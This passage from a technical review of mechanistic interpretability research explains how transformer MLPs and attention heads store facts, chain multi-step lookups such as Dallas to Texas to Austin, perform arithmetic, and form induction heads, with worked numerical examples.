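Earlier evidence that MLPs store facts came from causal tracing, a method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They ran a model on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose next word is "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the internal state at one position and layer to its original value, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, mainly through the MLPs.

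They also used this result to change facts. Let a be the vector of MLP activations for the subject, W the down projection, and v the output that would make the model give the new answer. A simple version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wa)aᵀ / (a · a)

Multiplying W′ by a gives exactly v, while any activation vector perpendicular to a gives the same output as before. Meng and colleagues used a refined version that also limits changes to the outputs for activation vectors common in ordinary text. Changing one matrix was enough to make a model continue text as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

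This evidence that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers looked weaker after Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing didn't predict where editing would work. Edits could succeed just as well in layers that tracing hadn't identified, and the choice of layer alone predicted success much better than the tracing results did. This makes sense because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so editing the MLP in any of many layers can make it add a vector for "Rome" large enough to outweigh what the other layers add. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the original answer came from there.

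In 2022, another group went further and reported "knowledge neurons", small sets of neurons whose activations controlled whether a model expressed a particular fact. Niu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was at best an oversimplification. They showed that the same methods could also find and edit neurons for grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. Edited facts often failed to carry over when a question was reworded or reversed the relation. A person who learns that a country has a new capital can also say which country that city is the capital of. An edit that fails this test has changed an association between words, but it is debatable whether it has changed what the model knows.

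Shone and Dunlap are less pessimistic, concluding in their third finding that facts are distributed but still readable. They too usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and recall ran through several paths that a person could interpret.

Suppose a model is asked for Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" leads the next-best answer by 4 logits, and ten neurons each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Ablating any one of them leaves a lead of 3.4, and the answer changes only when at least seven are ablated together. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would see little effect, even though each might have an obvious connection with Jordan, such as Chicago, tall athletes or the NBA. But being related to a fact is a fairly loose standard. A neuron for Chicago also bears on thousands of other facts,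 and a list of such neurons may not be enough to predict the model's answer.

### Building a memory by hand

Theorists have also worked out what weights an MLP would need to store a given list of facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of facts as a list of key vectors, each paired with one of several value vectors. An MLP stores the set if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. The margin is the smallest amount by which a right value's dot product exceeds a wrong one's.

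The counting argument that Adler and Shavit used for computing features also sets a lower limit on the parameters needed to store facts. If each of F keys can have any of F values, there are F^F possible sets of facts, so the parameters need at least F log₂ F bits, or about 9,970 for 1,000 facts. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as F log F.

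*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple recipe reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when keys and values point in random directions. The recipe uses gated neurons without the SiLU, so a neuron's activation is (g · x)(u · x).

1. Choose the reading vectors g and u of every neuron at random.
2. Feed in each key and record the activations.
3. For each fact, add to every neuron's writing vector the fact's value times that neuron's activation on the key.

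This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which things that are active together become connected. It involves no training.

In an example with three neurons and three capitals, the keys are three directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, and the values are three perpendicular directions, one for each city. Random reading vectors would be too noisy with so few neurons, so these neurons use hand-picked ones that give the activations x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂.

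| Key | Vector | Activations | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Paris |
| Italy | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.25, 0.75, 0.61) | Rome |
| Spain | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.25, 0.75, −0.61) | Madrid |

Step 3 gives these writing vectors:

w₁ = Paris + 0.25 Rome + 0.25 Madrid

w₂ = 0.75 Rome + 0.75 Madrid

w₃ = 0.61 Rome − 0.61 Madrid

For Italy, the output is 0.25 w₁ + 0.75 w₂ + 0.61 w₃, which comes to 0.25 Paris + 1.00 Rome + 0.25 Madrid. Rome has the largest coefficient, by a margin of 0.75, and the other two countries work equally well. The second neuron adds Rome and Madrid, and the third raises one relative to the other depending on its sign. Each neuron is easy to read, but the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy is spread over all three, much as Shone and Dunlap describe for a real model.

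The right answer gets a score of 1 because the activations for Italy match themselves perfectly. The unwanted scores of 0.25 come from the other two facts, whose activations are somewhat similar to Italy's. Garcia and colleagues call this cross-talk, and it limits how many facts the layer can store.

With m random neurons and a stream of width d, two different keys typically produce activation patterns that overlap by about 1/√m, and two random values overlap by about 1/√d. Each of the other facts therefore disturbs the score by about 1/√(md), with a random sign. Random signs partly cancel, so F facts together disturb it by about √(F/(md)). But every key has to beat every wrong answer, and the worst of so many cases is larger than a typical one by a factor of about √(log F). The margin is therefore at least

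1 − C√(F log F / (md))

for some constant C. It stays positive as long as md is larger than a fixed multiple of F log F. Since the three matrices have 3md parameters, the number of parameters needed grows like F log F. If the required multiple were 1, a layer with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 3.9 million facts. The true figure would be lower, partly because the keys in a real model are not random. Names that resemble one another have similar keys, and Garcia and colleagues show that such crowding raises the number of parameters needed.

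Dugan and colleagues explain the logarithm differently. F values can remain distinguishable when compressed into about log F dimensions, as with features in superposition. The MLP then has to produce about log F numbers for each of F keys, or F log F in total, and a final matrix expands them to the full width of the residual stream.

Earlier constructions had much weaker guarantees. The best could fall short of the limit by a factor of log¹¹ F, which is 1.7 billion for F = 1,000. It did far better in experiments, but still needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best construction of Garcia and colleagues, which fits the reading vectors to the keys and values. That construction in turn needed 6 to 10 times as many as MLPs trained by gradient descent, so trained MLPs store facts more compactly than any known construction.

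Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations between neurons. Because this is true even of an MLP that multiplies numbers, it doesn't show that trained MLPs work mainly by looking things up.

### Swapping in new facts

Inside a transformer, an MLP gets its keys from attention, and those keys contain some error. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of this with sequences that hid one key among meaningless tokens. An MLP that stored every fact when tested alone still gave wrong answers inside the transformer if its margin was close to zero. The error in the key could also grow with the number of meaningless tokens. In the example with the capitals, a key halfway between France and Italy gives Paris and Rome the same score. How many facts an MLP can usefully store therefore depends partly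 on how accurately attention picks out the subject.

If an MLP holds a model's facts, replacing it should replace the facts. To test this, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and their authors. Its MLP already stored the facts and was frozen during training, so the rest of the model had to learn to use it. They then built a second MLP that stored different authors for some books and swapped it in without further training.

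The score measured whether the model gave the new authors, still gave them when a question was rephrased, and kept the old authors for unchanged books. With 10% of the facts changed, the score was 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best method that adjusts existing weights. Perplexity on words unrelated to the facts rose by only 2%. A hand-built MLP also worked, scoring above 0.98.

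The swap shows that an MLP can be a replaceable store of facts that the rest of a transformer can query. But the experiment was designed to produce this result, since the MLP held the facts before training began and had no other function. In Llama, the layers that store facts also help choose between "does" and "do", so replacing one would remove much more than facts. The facts about any one person may also be spread over several layers.

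### Facts in attention and in the token vectors

Nonlinear neurons are not necessary for storing facts. The rule "add value times key for every fact" also works with a single matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Multiplying W by a key returns the key's value plus some cross-talk. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that linear memories like this one and MLP memories can both store a number of facts proportional to their number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. An attention head's value and output matrices together form a linear map, which can serve as a linear memory. On an artificial recall task, a one-layer transformer can reach 100% accuracy if either its attention or its MLP has enough parameters to store all the facts.

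This allows a rough estimate of how much attention could store in a real model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value and output matrices have 21 million parameters per layer and the MLP has 176 million. If both stored the same number of facts per parameter, attention would hold about 11% of the facts. There is some evidence that attention does store facts. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that the heads that extract an attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

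If the residual stream contains just the sum of a first name and a surname, though, a linear memory can't favour basketball for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without favouring it just as much, on average, for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Something nonlinear has to combine the names first. In Pythia, the MLPs do this, but attention patterns are also nonlinear and could in principle do it too.

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) prove in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* that attention can memorise next tokens without any MLP. The model must learn which token follows each text in a list, where the texts can be of any length. For each text, they concatenate the outputs of all heads, before the output matrix is applied, into one long vector. If these vectors are linearly independent, solving a system of linear equations gives an output matrix that maps each one to the right token.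 Most of the proof shows that suitable queries and keys make the vectors independent.

With H heads of width h and a stream of width d, one layer can memorise at least Hh + d texts. For a layer with 32 heads of width 128 and a stream of 4,096, that is 8,192 texts, at a cost of about 8,200 attention parameters each. This is very inefficient compared with F log F, but it is only a guarantee. When Dana and colleagues trained small attention-only models on pairs of tokens, the models memorised more than the formula promises, and the number grew with the square of the head width instead of in proportion to it. (Experiments on the knowledge capacity of larger models without MLPs are a separate matter.)

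Facts don't have to be in attention or MLP weights at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, put them in the vectors from which the tokens start. Suppose every person is one token, and the model has to answer R kinds of question, such as where they were born or what they do for a living. Each person's vector consists of R blocks, and each block holds the answer to one question as a code of zeros and ones. Attention brings the vector to the position of the question, and the MLP picks out the right block. A neuron can do this for one digit of the code with the activation

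ReLU(digit + question − 1)

where "question" is 1 if the text asks for this block and 0 otherwise. It has the same form as the idealised Michael Jordan neuron, but it holds no fact about anyone. It works for every person in the model.

For N people and R kinds of question, the construction needs a stream of 6R log N + 1 dimensions. With a million people, ten kinds of question and logarithms to base 2, that is about 1,200 dimensions for ten million facts. The total number of parameters is no smaller than in other designs, because the table must hold a million vectors of that length. R attention heads, one for each kind of question, can select the block instead of an MLP.

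Small transformers that learned their own token vectors arrived at a similar solution. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained MLP and gave the model new token vectors that encoded an entirely different set of facts, and it answered correctly without retraining. The Stanford experiment had instead introduced new facts through a new MLP. Both models were small and artificial, and in each case the facts ended up in the part that the researchers had left free to hold them.

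A large language model can't rely on the second design from the start, because most names span several tokens and the token table has no entry for "Michael Jordan". Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that vectors of this kind could instead form in the middle of the network, which would fit what happens in Pythia. The early MLPs would write Jordan's attributes into the stream at his surname. From then on, the vector would work like one of these blocks of answers, and later MLP layers would only select from it.

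### What "stored in the MLP" can mean

For the athletes in Pythia, the phrase is accurate in a fairly strong sense. Before layers 2 to 6, a classifier given the summed name vectors identifies the sport correctly about half the time, compared with a third by chance. After these layers, the reduced model is right 86% of the time. The text contains no other clue to the sport, so most of this information must come from the weights of the five MLP layers.

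But the fact isn't stored in any single place in the MLP weights, and the model needs its other parts to recall it. If head 20 in layer 16 stopped attending to "Jordan", the model could fail to answer even with every MLP weight intact. Beckmann compares facts in weights to what philosophers call dispositional beliefs, which a person holds without currently thinking about them. The link between Jordan and basketball is in the weights whatever text the model is processing, but it has an effect only when something triggers it.

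Storing a fact is also hard to separate from computing with it. Even the idealised Jordan neuron must compute an AND before retrieving a fact. Beckmann points out that any matrix multiplication can be described equally well as combining many inputs into each output or as retrieving a stored vector for each input. One way to tell retrieval from combination might be to divide the largest weight leading to an output feature by the sum of all the weights leading to it, ignoring signs. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.9, which suggests that a single input triggers a memory. Twenty equal weights give 0.05, which suggests that the layer combines evidence. Beckmann proposes testing this on trained models, using interpretable features instead of raw neurons.

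The difference matters because a lookup can involve a lot of nonlinear computation without any reasoning. Five layers of neurons retrieve the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but they can only retrieve what was stored during training. If a text describes someone as "the brother of Michael Jordan's best-known teammate", that person's sport is probably not stored under that description, so the model would have to combine several facts to find it.

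## Multi-step questions and arithmetic inside one forward pass

A language model runs through all its layers once for each token it produces, and each run is called a forward pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a problem over many passes, because each written step becomes input to later passes. If it has to answer immediately, it must do every intermediate step within one pass. Short multi-step questions answered this way are a good test of the claim that MLP layers do the reasoning, because researchers know which intermediate steps to look for.

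### From Dallas to Austin

Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between "capital", "Dallas" and "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) using a cross-layer transcoder, a set of 30 million features that replaces all the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They kept the model's own attention patterns and added a correction for the transcoder's errors on this prompt. Then they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak contributions, and grouped similar features by hand.

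The result, called an attribution graph, has two main branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital city. The branches meet in features that raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the model seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

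A graph of a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the real one, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer.

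Each step still retrieves a stored fact, but the process is more than recall because the result of the first lookup becomes an input to the second. Once a layer has written "Texas" to the residual stream, every later layer can read it. The layers that link Texas to Austin therefore have to come after those that link Dallas to Texas. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier studies that traced some errors on two-step questions to this ordering. In those cases, the second step came too late, in layers that lacked what they needed to carry it out, even though earlier layers may have had it.

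The method favours the MLP layers because every feature in the graph stands in for part of an MLP layer, so any intermediate step that appears as a feature looks like an MLP step. Attention appears only in the connections between features. If a head turned "Dallas" into "Texas" while copying it, the graph would show an ordinary connection. Heads can do at least some work of this kind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that, in a smaller, 18-layer model, some connections from features for Michael Jordan to the logit of "basketball" ran through attention heads alone.

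The Dallas question is also one of the successes the researchers chose to present. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried.

### The same question in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis without a transcoder, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about state capitals. Their tracing method kept a neuron if its score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. For the Dallas question it kept 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude:

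| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some of them respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | the word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | the word in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
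| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

The layers are in roughly the right order, from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The match with Claude's groups is less impressive because the researchers already knew those groups when they selected 23 of the 257 neurons. The labels are also imprecise. For example, one of the two Dallas neurons is mostly about Houston.

Steering is a better test. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the most likely next token. Five of the six groups changed that token in the way their labels suggested. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The sixth group, "state", never changed the top answer, perhaps because "capital" and "Dallas" already point to Austin so strongly that the word "state" adds little.

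Arora and colleagues then steered a single neuron, L23/N8079−, the neuron for "is" in statements about state capitals, across all 50 questions. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its original value switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in its hidden activations. But the same neuron has this effect for many states, so it can't be the source of the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It seems to influence whether the model names a capital or a state, while other components supply the particular city.

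Picking 23 neurons by hand won't work for large numbers of questions. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, automates the process and uses a language model to summarise what activates each group of neurons and what the group contributes to the output.

### How intermediate concepts spread

The Dallas example is a single question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tests intermediate steps more systematically with the J-lens, the method Shone and Dunlap used to translate writing vectors into words. The J-lens also gives a direction in the residual stream for every token, so the researchers could swap the amounts of two such directions and leave the rest of the stream unchanged.

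For example, the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions spiders, but the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this type, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", because then both swaps should work in the same layers.

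Both attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream, so changing it in these tests doesn't show which of the two computed "spider". The researchers also measured how such concepts spread by feeding single directions into each MLP layer and comparing the length of the output with that for random directions. In the middle layers, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The writing vectors of individual neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs that were hardly longer. This measure is rough because an MLP layer never receives one direction by itself in normal use.

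Attention heads carry the same concepts from one position to another, and a small number of them seem to specialise in it. The researchers ranked the heads in the middle layers by how strongly and accurately their value and output matrices copy J-lens directions, then ablated the top 1%. In the layers most affected, 67% of the J-lens's top-ranked words stayed near the top, compared with 86% when they ablated as many random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions (2% for random heads). In another experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to report it. The model succeeded 54% of the time with these heads intact and 9% without them.

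MLP layers therefore strengthen intermediate concepts at a given position, and a few attention heads make them available at later positions. Neither result shows which component first computed the concept.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers can study arithmetic more closely because they can write down exactly what the model has to compute. The simplest case is addition modulo a fixed number, where the total starts again from zero on reaching that number, as on a clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. It represented each number as a point on each of several circles and added numbers by adding their angles.

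On a clock with 12 hours, the number a has the angle θ = 30a degrees and the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). To add 8 and 7, the network needs the point at 240 + 210 = 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. It can get there from the coordinates of the two numbers:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 8 and 7, the first line gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is the correct angle.

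The formulas multiply a function of the first number by a function of the second. A linear map can't compute this product, so the network has to use one of its nonlinear parts. Neurons can compute it, at least approximately, and so can attention.

Zhong and colleagues showed later in 2023 that small models can also avoid the multiplication. When they forced attention to give every position the same weight, the model averaged the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 7.5, and doubling that gives 15, or 3 o'clock. Attention only averages here, and the neurons do all the nonlinear computation. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles that turn at different speeds solves this problem. With ordinary attention, models could learn the first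 method, in which attention does part of the multiplication.

So very similar models can divide the same task differently among their components, and neurons don't have to do the nonlinear part of addition just because they do in one model.

Large language models also seem to use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a kind of helix. One direction in the residual stream grows steadily with the number, while other pairs of directions trace circles with periods such as 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, so adding 6 and 9 on it gives 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b in the same way as the small networks. They could describe the outputs of important heads and MLP layers, and the readings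 of individual neurons, in terms of these helices, and intervening on the helices affected the models' answers. It is easier to show that the results of addition lie on a helix than to show how the neurons multiply the coordinates to produce them.

### Heuristics and lookup tables

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons that mattered for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They recorded which pairs of numbers activated each neuron and which numbers its writing vector promoted. No single neuron computed the answer. Most followed simple rules, or heuristics, such as responding when one of the numbers falls in a certain range or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number.

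Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one neuron adds 2 to the logits of all numbers from 90 to 99, a second adds 2 to those of all numbers that end in 5, and a third adds 1 to those of all odd numbers. Then the logit of 95 rises by 5, while those of 93 and 85 rise by 3 each. Together the neurons pick out the right answer, although no single neuron computes the sum.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle sums in symbols, words and program code. It also summarises earlier findings about arithmetic heuristic neurons. They are mostly in the middle and later layers, and ablating them badly damages a model's arithmetic but has much less effect on many of its other abilities. Some neurons that clearly matter for arithmetic don't fit any rule that Nikankin and colleagues considered.

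The heuristics and the helices are probably two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that reads from a circle of period 10 gets a signal that rises and falls with the last digit, and its nonlinearity keeps only the peaks. A plot of its activation would show it responding to numbers with particular last digits.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. Attention brings information about both numbers to the "=" sign, where features that replace the MLP layers in the analysis process it along several paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. In another, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. If the estimate is off by no more than five, the sum must be 95.

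The interventions mostly fitted this picture. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a step like this between the two numbers and their sum. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" directly. The same problem arises for neurons that recall an athlete's sport, as in the example of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

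The argument assumes that a feature has only one reading vector. A gated neuron has two, and can get around it. Let s be the sum of the two numbers, and suppose the gate reading is 2s − 9 and the linear reading is 11 − 2s:

| Sum | Gate reading | SiLU of gate | Linear reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.86 | −1 | −2.86 |

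The activation is positive only when the sum is 5. This requires the residual stream to represent the size of both numbers linearly, as the helix does. A model with gated neurons, such as Llama, may therefore not need the extra step, and a transcoder with one reading vector per feature could make the computation appear to take more steps than it does.

Claude also uses its memorised addition table when a text calls for an addition without writing it as a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

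The model works through longer calculations in sequence. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the J-lens ranking, 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. Interventions at different depths confirmed that the model used the values in this order.

### What frozen attention patterns hide

In most of these studies, attention only delivers the inputs. But the tracing methods make this result almost inevitable, because they hold the attention patterns fixed and so leave out any effect features have on where heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues also held the patterns fixed when they tested their graphs, so their tests could not have revealed an error from this omission. Arora and colleagues instead steered the original model, whose patterns could change.

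This may not matter much for the Dallas question, since the text names only one city. It would matter for "Ann lives in Dallas and Bob lives in Oakland. The capital of Bob's state is". A graph with fixed patterns could show Oakland leading to California and California to Sacramento, and so look complete, but it would leave out how the model chose Oakland over Dallas, the step that requires understanding the text.

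Ameisen and colleagues call this a significant limitation and say it made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. One example was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because the text contained a "B", but the graph did not show why the model chose that letter over "A" or "C".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention patterns. If the residual stream at both positions is a sum of features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair. With two features on each side, and W for the product of the head's query and key matrices, this gives

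(q₁ + q₂)ᵀ W (k₁ + k₂) = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

A large positive term means that this pair of features makes the head attend to that position. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, so they knew which scores were worth explaining.

In the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the right option, and their scores were higher still when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. The choice between the options thus happened in the attention scores, but the model had to compute the "correct answer" feature first. Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace the feature's origin, because the errors of their sparse autoencoders hid much of the input that came from other positions.

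Another case was the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is", which the model completes with "grand". The original graph had shown features for "small" activating features for "large". The new analysis found that a limited number of attention heads made this change while copying the information. Suppressing the "opposite" features that guided these heads made the model give synonyms of "small" instead.

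The results on checking statements are the most relevant to reasoning. Kamath and colleagues found that when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the colour fits, and others do so if it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the inputs to both kinds of head changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", and scaling the output of a single head could be enough to change the answer. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the one in the question.

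The same heads also check sums. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, features at "23" that represent numbers five apart interact with the feature for 5. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses the signs of these interactions. Again there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum before comparing it with 23. Claude therefore appears to produce sums mainly with features that stand in for MLP layers, but to check them partly in its attention scores. Earlier layers still had to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart, and MLP layers may well have done this.

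Tracing scores this way has drawbacks. With a hundred features at each position, a single score involves 10,000 feature pairs. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, through softmax, so a full explanation has to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. This choice made the effects of MLP layers nonlinear again and harder to interpret.

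Other researchers have looked for simpler descriptions of what heads respond to. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few dimensions of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) similarly identifies groups of dimensions in the queries and keys of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B. It finds groups for categories of things and for binding (keeping track of what belongs to what), which the question about Ann and Bob requires. It then calculates how much each group contributes to an attention score.

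*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further until most of its attention weights disappear. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of a connection in the retrained model took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. The graphs are easier to read, but the extra training might also change how the model's computation is split between attention and neurons.

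Fixed attention patterns remain common because they keep the calculations simple and exact. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoders to study how models plan ahead, still freezes these patterns and acknowledges that its graphs leave out how features affect where heads attend.

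## What attention computes without help from neurons

Attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 turned "small" into "large" and checked sums, but MLP layers may have prepared the information that these heads compared. Models without MLP layers give cleaner evidence. They can still form induction heads, which follow a rule that an MLP can't follow by itself.

### An induction head on five tokens

After the text "r 7 k 2 r", with one token per character, 7 is a good guess for the next token because it followed r the first time. An MLP can't make this prediction alone, because at the last position it receives the vector for r, which is the same whether the text began with "r 7" or "r 2".

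Two attention heads in successive layers can continue a repeated sequence. Suppose r is at position 1, 7 is at position 2, and the current token is r again. The first head copies each token to the next position, using a separate part of the residual stream so that the copy doesn't get mixed up with the token already there. The second, called the induction head, uses the current r as its query and the copies as its keys. Position 2 matches best because it holds a copy of the first r, so the head copies the token there, 7, and raises its logit.

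If a match scores 8 and everything else scores 0, the induction head's weights at the last position are as follows:

| Position | Token | Copy of previous token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | none | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 7 | r | 8 | 0.9987 |
| 3 | k | 7 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 2 | k | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | r | 2 | 0 | 0.0003 |

For "r 2 k 7 r", the weights would be the same and the answer would be 2. The rule also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, so it can't be a stored association.

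In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer transformers. They generated text with the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters was followed by the same character throughout a sequence, and that character was picked anew for each sequence. From the second occurrence of a trigger, a two-layer transformer predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. These models also had MLP layers, but an MLP could not make up for the missing second attention layer.

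When the triggers varied, the induction head was active on every repeated character. The model then needed a way to choose between the copied character and the prediction from ordinary letter statistics, because the induction head doesn't make that choice.

### Picking out a name and passing on a task

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a larger circuit in GPT-2 Small that helps the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the ice cream to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the heads that copy names, so that they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The circuit performs this simple inference by elimination with 26 of the model's 144 heads. Ablating any one MLP layer other than the first did little damage.

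Later work found that parts of the circuit are also used in other tasks. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same heads to name the colour of an object in a list. Also in 2023, McDougall and colleagues explained a head that had seemed to work against the right answer. The head lowers the logits of words that earlier layers already predict and that occur in the text, which stops the model from copying too readily. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's measured faithfulness can depend heavily on the ablation method, so the list of 26 heads is less exact than it looks.

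Attention heads can also pass on information about which task to do. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model has to work out from the examples that it should name opposites. Todd and colleagues (2023) averaged the outputs of a few heads over many prompts of this kind and summed the averages into what they called a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples, the model still often named the opposite. The heads had therefore extracted the task from the examples, but later layers, which include MLPs, still had to find the right word.

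Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. Ablating function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had acted as induction heads earlier in training, so simple copying may be a step toward a more abstract mechanism.

### A head that imitates a neuron

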